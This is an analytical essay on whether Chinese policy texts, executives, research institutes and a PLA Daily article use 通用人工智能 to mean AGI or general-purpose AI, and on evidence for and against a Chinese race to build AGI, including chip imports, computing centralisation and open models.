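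Less than two weeks after the session, the *People's Daily* published a long article that did discuss AGI. Tang Jie (2025), a Tsinghua University professor and the founder of the AI company Zhipu, began by quoting Xi's remarks and defined 通用人工智能 as a system that learns efficiently, generalises, and can set and complete its own tasks in complex, changing environments. Tang also wanted research on "superalignment", so that people could keep effective oversight of superintelligent AI. "AGI" is clearly the right translation here. But Tang was writing as an expert, and his company would benefit if the government agreed with him.

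In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" opinions, a policy for putting AI to use across the economy. It set adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 (State Council, 2025). The consultancy Trivium China, in *The AI Plus initiative*, calls the absence of AGI and superintelligence a "glaring omission". The closest passage in CSET's translation calls for basic theory, new model architectures and exploration of several technical paths. Some of that research could lead towards AGI, but it would also produce better and cheaper chatbots.

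Trivium thought China's real race was against an ageing, shrinking population, which made raising productivity urgent. It also thought an AGI policy might follow if the rest of the world kept talking about AGI. Chinese officials had adopted the word "metaverse" within a year of Mark Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for it, then used it mainly for industrial applications of virtual reality.

### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

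About seven months later, 通用人工智能 appeared again in a national document, the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, literally "explore development paths for general-use AI". The LessWrong post discussed in the previous section described the phrase as a declaration that China would develop AGI, and commenters objected that the term was ambiguous.

They were right, but the case for "AGI" is stronger here than it was in 2023. The phrase closely resembles item 11 of Beijing's measures, 探索通用人工智能新路径, "explore new paths for general-use AI". By 2026, though, China already had plenty of general-purpose AI, and people usually look for paths to something they don't have yet.

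State media had also changed how they used the term. Around the start of 2026, a Huanqiu article reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, had advised Silicon Valley to be less obsessed with 通用人工智能 and learn from China's practical uses of AI. Here the term can only mean AGI. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* published a conversation between Peng, one of its commentators, and Zeng, an AI safety researcher (Peng and Zeng 2026). They used a separate term, 超级人工智能, for superintelligence. Peng remarked that people discuss 通用人工智能 with enthusiasm, while Zeng would rather slow down a little than build superintelligence without a firm safety foundation. Used alongside the term for superintelligence, 通用人工智能 seems to mean a level of ability rather than a type of product.

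Even so, "explore" is a cautious verb. The Huanqiu article also quotes the Party's proposals for the Five-Year Plan, which call for seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. So the plan probably does refer to AGI, as something worth investigating, but the LessWrong headline made the commitment sound much firmer than it does in Chinese.

### Johnson's case that AGI is central

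Johnson's 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, published before the Five-Year Plan, has the most developed argument that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy. Johnson thinks that applying AI and building AGI support each other, whereas sceptics often assume that China must choose between them. In Johnson's account, applications bring in money and political legitimacy, and frontier research gives China technology that foreigners can't cut off. Johnson also traces the idea through local governments, which act as testbeds for national policy, from a Beijing research institute in 2020 to the city's 2023 measures and then to a Shanghai programme in April 2025 with subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

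OpenAI sells subscriptions while pursuing AGI, and a government could likewise promote practical uses of AI while pursuing AGI. A document about AI in factories is therefore not evidence that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

The argument is much weaker when applied to the central government's own documents. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials, in a meeting readout, to coordinate 通用大模型和行业专用大模型 (general-purpose and industry-specific large models). Johnson takes this as a sign that AGI had been "written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". But 通用 here distinguishes general-purpose models from industry-specific ones and doesn't refer to AGI.

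Johnson makes similar changes elsewhere. In CSET's translation, the "AI+" opinions call for companies whose operations are "based on AI", but Johnson describes their operating logic as "rooted in general intelligence". Johnson also says Beijing's measures include "AGI evaluation platforms", where the AGORA translation has platforms for evaluating large models. Each change is small, but they all move the meaning closer to AGI, and a reader who doesn't know Chinese couldn't tell this from Johnson's account.

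Johnson also describes a steady rise of AGI from "implicit objective to explicit policy goal". That story leans on the claim, at odds with Johnson's own quotation from the 2017 plan, that early policy avoided the term. The wording of the main central texts doesn't rise steadily either:

| Date | Central text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | The 2017 plan | 通用人工智能, once, in a list of research topics |
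| October 2018 | Politburo study session | No 通用人工智能 |
| April 2023 | Politburo economic meeting | 通用人工智能 |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | 新一代人工智能 (new-generation AI) |
| June 2025 | Industry ministry meeting | 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) |
| August 2025 | "AI+" opinions | No 通用人工智能 |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | 通用人工智能, as something to explore |

Johnson doesn't discuss the April 2023 readout, although it was the best central evidence available at the time. Johnson calls the April 2025 session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, partly because "new-generation AI" had included general AI since 2017. But the 2017 plan also put chips, drones and virtual reality under that name, so Xi's use of the phrase doesn't single out general AI.

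Treating applications and frontier research as two halves of one AGI strategy raises a deeper problem. If factory software, chips, data and basic theory all count as support for AGI, it is hard to think of an AI policy that would count as evidence against such a strategy. Johnson shows that China's policies are compatible with an AGI goal, but showing that the goal is central would take more specific evidence, such as a dedicated budget, a deadline, or the kind of centralised project that ChinaTalk looked for in early 2025 and didn't find.

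## What companies, institutes and military writers mean by the term

Chinese officials rarely explain what they mean by 通用人工智能. Statements by the heads of Chinese AI companies are easier to translate, partly because many of them use the English abbreviation "AGI" in Chinese sentences instead of the Chinese term.

### Company founders

In a 2024 interview that Chan quotes, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said 我们目的地是AGI, "Our destination is AGI". Translating this as "Our destination is general-purpose AI" would be wrong, because DeepSeek had already released general-purpose AI, in the form of language models that could chat, translate and write code.

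Reading "AGI" as "general-purpose AI" also doesn't fit statements by people who doubt that AGI is close. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, said that "today's most powerful AI is far from AGI", according to ChinaTalk. His remark would be odd if "AGI" meant general-purpose AI, because Baidu was selling a general-purpose chatbot.

The AI company Zhipu is nearly as clear. Its founder, Tang Jie, whose *People's Daily* article called for research on controlling superintelligence, has described the company's AGI research in similar terms. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in a podcast interview that Zhipu's original purpose was 探索AGI到底是什么, to "explore what AGI ultimately is". Zhang certainly means AGI, but the word 到底 marks the question as still open, so he is also admitting that nobody at the company has worked out what AGI would be.

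Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, defined AGI in a speech in autumn 2025. In the English version, AGI is "an intelligent system with human-level general cognitive abilities". The Chinese is 具备人类通用认知能力的智能系统, literally a system "possessing humans' general cognitive abilities". Here 通用 describes the abilities and not the AI, much as "general" describes "intelligence" in the English term. Wu also said AI would move past AGI to superintelligence (超级人工智能), which could improve itself.

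Wu had defined AGI differently earlier in 2025, saying it would be able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities and calling it Alibaba's "ultimate goal." Wu's commercial reasoning was that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. By autumn, Wu was calling AGI a "starting point" instead.

Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* warns that these statements often reflect an executive's personal views, because many companies have no agreed definition of AGI. Founders also need investors, and "AGI" sounds more exciting than "office software". That is a reason to doubt their sincerity or their chances of success, but "AGI" is still the right translation even when a founder is exaggerating.

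The term is harder to interpret in platform names. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a CSET study (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), describes a platform that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced in 2021. They called it the 武汉通用人工智能平台 and said it would be a basis for 自主可控通用人工智能, which the study translates as "autonomously controllable AGI". In Chinese policy writing, 自主可控 normally means that China itself controls a technology and doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, though an English reader might take the translation to mean a machine that acts on its own.

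The platform's immediate purpose was to bring AI into Wuhan's industry, science and commerce, and by September 2024 the city's AI computing centre reportedly served 300 companies. "General-purpose AI" describes that work better than "AGI". But the developers also described their main model as coming closer to human understanding and reasoning, so they may have meant the name to include AGI as a later goal.

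### The Beijing institute in two English versions

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has the disputed term in its Chinese name, 北京通用人工智能研究院. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* calls AGI the "sole mission" of this state-backed institute, which opened in late 2020 with room for a staff of 1,000. It defines AGI as software that "emulates or exceeds human cognitive ability on most tasks". But CSET's translation of the January 2025 interview with the institute's director, Zhu Songchun, uses "general purpose AI".

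People who read only the profile will imagine scientists building an artificial mind with government support, while those who read only the interview may imagine a competitor to ChatGPT. Much of what Zhu says will then make little sense to them. For example, Zhu told Yuan that it was a misconception to think general AI was simply big data, big computing power and large models, but that description roughly fits most general-purpose AI on the market.

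Zhu also requires general AI to complete an unlimited range of tasks, to notice for itself what needs doing, and to base its decisions on values instead of being passively driven by data. A chatbot that waits for instructions doesn't notice tasks for itself, but it is still general-purpose AI.

The interview's title also changed in translation. The Chinese title, 通用人工智能不仅是科技竞争，更是叙事权争夺, says roughly that 通用人工智能 is "not only a technological competition but, even more, a struggle over who controls the narrative". CSET's English title begins "The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence", which uses a milder name for the technology but adds the idea of a race. Zhu does discuss competition and says that China can seize the initiative in general AI. But he also complains that other countries have accepted an American story about AI, and advises China not to rush about in response to foreign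 narratives.

"AGI" is the better translation for Zhu, who uses it when speaking English, but it can also mislead readers because many Americans associate AGI with ever-larger language models, an approach Zhu rejects as wasteful. Zhu said in English on the state broadcaster CGTN, in remarks published by Geopolitechs, that most company people who talk about AGI haven't researched it deeply and use the term to raise money.

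Zhu's example is Tongtong, a simulated child. Tongtong began in a small room with some toys on a desktop, and later got an apartment with a washing machine, a simulated family and a place at a kindergarten. Zhu calls Tongtong "really the first AGI agent". Tongtong isn't AGI by CSET's definition, because a character who does household chores in a simulation doesn't match people at most cognitive tasks. Zhu seems to be using "AGI" for a kind of machine that learns by growing up, whatever level it has reached. A careful translation would need to use "AGI" and probably add a footnote explaining this usage.

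The institute has state support, so it is also better evidence of official interest than founders' statements. Zhu has told state bodies that the project is comparable in strategic importance to "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. This shows how much importance Zhu wants the state to attach to AGI, but does not establish that the state agreed. ChinaTalk found that Xi Jinping had invoked that programme in general terms but had not turned the idea into a concerted push for AGI.

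Public institutes in Chongqing and at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei also have 通用人工智能 in their names. Their public funding is evidence that the Chinese state has at least some interest in AGI. But support for research doesn't make AGI a national goal, just as the research topics in the 2017 plan don't.

### A general's article on AGI and war

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), whose Chinese headline contains "AGI". Rong and Hu work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and designed the army's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

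An editor's note at the top of the article gives 通用人工智能 (AGI) once and describes it as a form of intelligence "on par with that of humans". After that, the article uses only the letters "AGI". The translator, who posted an English version on LessWrong, says in notes that the authors did this to signal that they meant the transformative technology and not general-purpose AI.

In most of the article, the term means AGI. Rong and Hu reject the view that AGI would merely improve existing weapons, because they expect it to speed up science. They worry that AGI would favour attack over defence and so tempt countries to strike first. They also ask whether people could still control a machine that surpassed them, and conclude that AI must remain under human control.

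Rong and Hu then call large language models "a representative form of AGI". If that is true, AGI already existed in January 2025 and millions of people were using it. Earlier in the article, though, they report the common view that large models "prefigure" a future AGI. They also describe AGI making deepfakes and swaying public opinion before a conflict, which AI could already do. A translator should therefore keep "AGI", since it appears in the original, but readers shouldn't assume that it always refers to a human-level machine.

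In the editor's afterword, Ye Chaoyang returns to the Chinese term without the letters "AGI" and describes AI's development from weak to strong and from specialised to 通用. The translator chose "general-purpose AI" there to reflect the term's ambiguity, so the English version uses both translations, although the original piece filled only one newspaper page.

*PLA Daily*'s editors check that articles fit military and Party positions, so the article shows that officers are allowed to discuss AGI openly, including the risk of losing control of it. It also shows that at least two people who teach senior commanders had thought about the subject. But a single signed article is limited evidence of policy, and this one appeared in a discussion section and contains no programme, budget or order. Rong and Hu urge readers to treat AGI as a priority in future operations, which suggests, if anything,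 that they thought the army wasn't doing so yet.

The translator found no visible follow-up. Chinese military writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and ways to use DeepSeek's models. The translator still concludes that it would be wrong to assume China's "uppermost echelons" have no strategic thinking on AGI. That warning seems fair, though the two professors do not belong to that group.

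### From company ambitions to a national race

The executives' statements quoted above show that some Chinese companies want AGI. People often move from this to the much broader claim that *China* is racing to build AGI, without noticing the difference. In a single sentence, Hannas and colleagues present DeepSeek's rise as confirmation of a race between China and the United States to build AGI, which they describe as a goal shared by DeepSeek, other companies, institutes and "the national government". DeepSeek's aim is well supported, but its success isn't evidence of the government's aim, which needs to be shown separately.

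The step has some support, because Chinese companies depend on official goodwill more than American ones do, and the state is involved in some of them. State-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025. Liang has met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang, and Li invited the founder of the AI company MiniMax to a meeting in early 2026, weeks after the company's stock-market listing. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years at an event that Zhipu's chief executive helped chair.

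However, none of this commits the government to the founders' goal. The bank's money is also for robotics, new materials and low-altitude aircraft. At Xi's meeting with business leaders, hardware companies such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD had the most prestigious seats. Officials can like a company for its exports, or for the confidence it gives investors, without sharing its founder's ideas about machine intelligence.

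Wanting AGI is also different from racing for it, because a country in a race expects a large reward for arriving first. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, told a Beijing summit in January 2026 that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and even do better in some areas. That is a plan to follow and then catch up, although a speaker might also say it to make the best of being behind. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

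Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, made the best-known case against the race claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a June 2025 paper. He found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI. He called the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes.

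He and Kristy Loke set out more of the reasoning in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They found a government trying to spread AI through the economy and manage its risks, with no sign of major investment in an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that American companies use the race story to lobby for lighter regulation and government help. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an early example. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The companies' motive is a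 good reason to check such claims carefully, but it doesn't show whether China is racing.

The main gap in Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is defence. According to Rong and Hu's translator, he acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector, and a secret AGI project might well be military. The *PLA Daily* article shows some military interest in AGI, but an army with a secret programme would be unlikely to describe it in a newspaper. It is therefore safer to say that there is little public evidence that China is racing to AGI than to say that it is not racing.

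### Three tests that do not depend on translation

In February 2026, Chan proposed judging Beijing's aims by its actions rather than its wording. If Beijing were racing to build AGI, Chan argued, it would import as many advanced chips as it could, centralise computing power, and push companies to keep their best models closed.

This approach is better than Chan's argument from the texts themselves. Chan quotes the 2023 *People's Daily* explanation as evidence that the Politburo meant something milder than AGI, but the passage also calls 通用人工智能 "strong AI" that makes inferences in a human-like way.

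The H200, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia, is the test case for chip imports. In February, Chan judged that Beijing was balancing imports against support for Chinese chipmakers. Beijing has since let some H200s in. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials told leading companies in July that they could apply to buy limited numbers, possibly under 200,000 in total. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

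By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences allowed each Chinese company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. By comparison, American companies put hundreds of thousands of AI chips into a single data centre.

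Import figures leave out any chips these companies use abroad. Even so, Beijing chose to limit purchases, whereas a government in a hurry would have a strong reason to let in every chip Washington would license.

But a government that expected AGI in fifteen years might sensibly protect its own chipmakers first, so slow chip imports are stronger evidence against a rush to build AGI than against a long-term goal of building it.

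**Centralised computing power.** Chan found no sign that Beijing was taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba. China is building a national computing network, but officials describe it as a long-term project to make better use of scattered capacity. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 fits that description. Specialists writing for DigiChina found that it gives central planners more say over where local governments build data centres, mainly to prevent waste. The plan also encourages organisations to move onto clouds run by companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

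This is good evidence against a state-run AGI project, but weaker evidence against a race that the state leaves to companies. Chan describes the United States as racing to AGI, though Washington has not taken over Microsoft's data centres either.

Developers of open models let anyone download the trained model. It would be strange for a government to allow this if it hoped to monopolise the technology. In February, Beijing was promoting open models heavily. At a Shanghai conference in July, Xi again praised open source, and the heads of Chinese AI companies reported no pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But the press also reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced Chinese models.

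Such restrictions would be the clearest move towards race-like behaviour on any of Chan's tests. But a government trying to hoard an AGI breakthrough would probably not have its leader praise open source at a major conference.

Export restrictions would also let officials hold back a new model without mentioning 通用人工智能. But officials might use them simply to protect a valuable export, so even a refusal to release a model would not be evidence of a race unless the reason for it were known.
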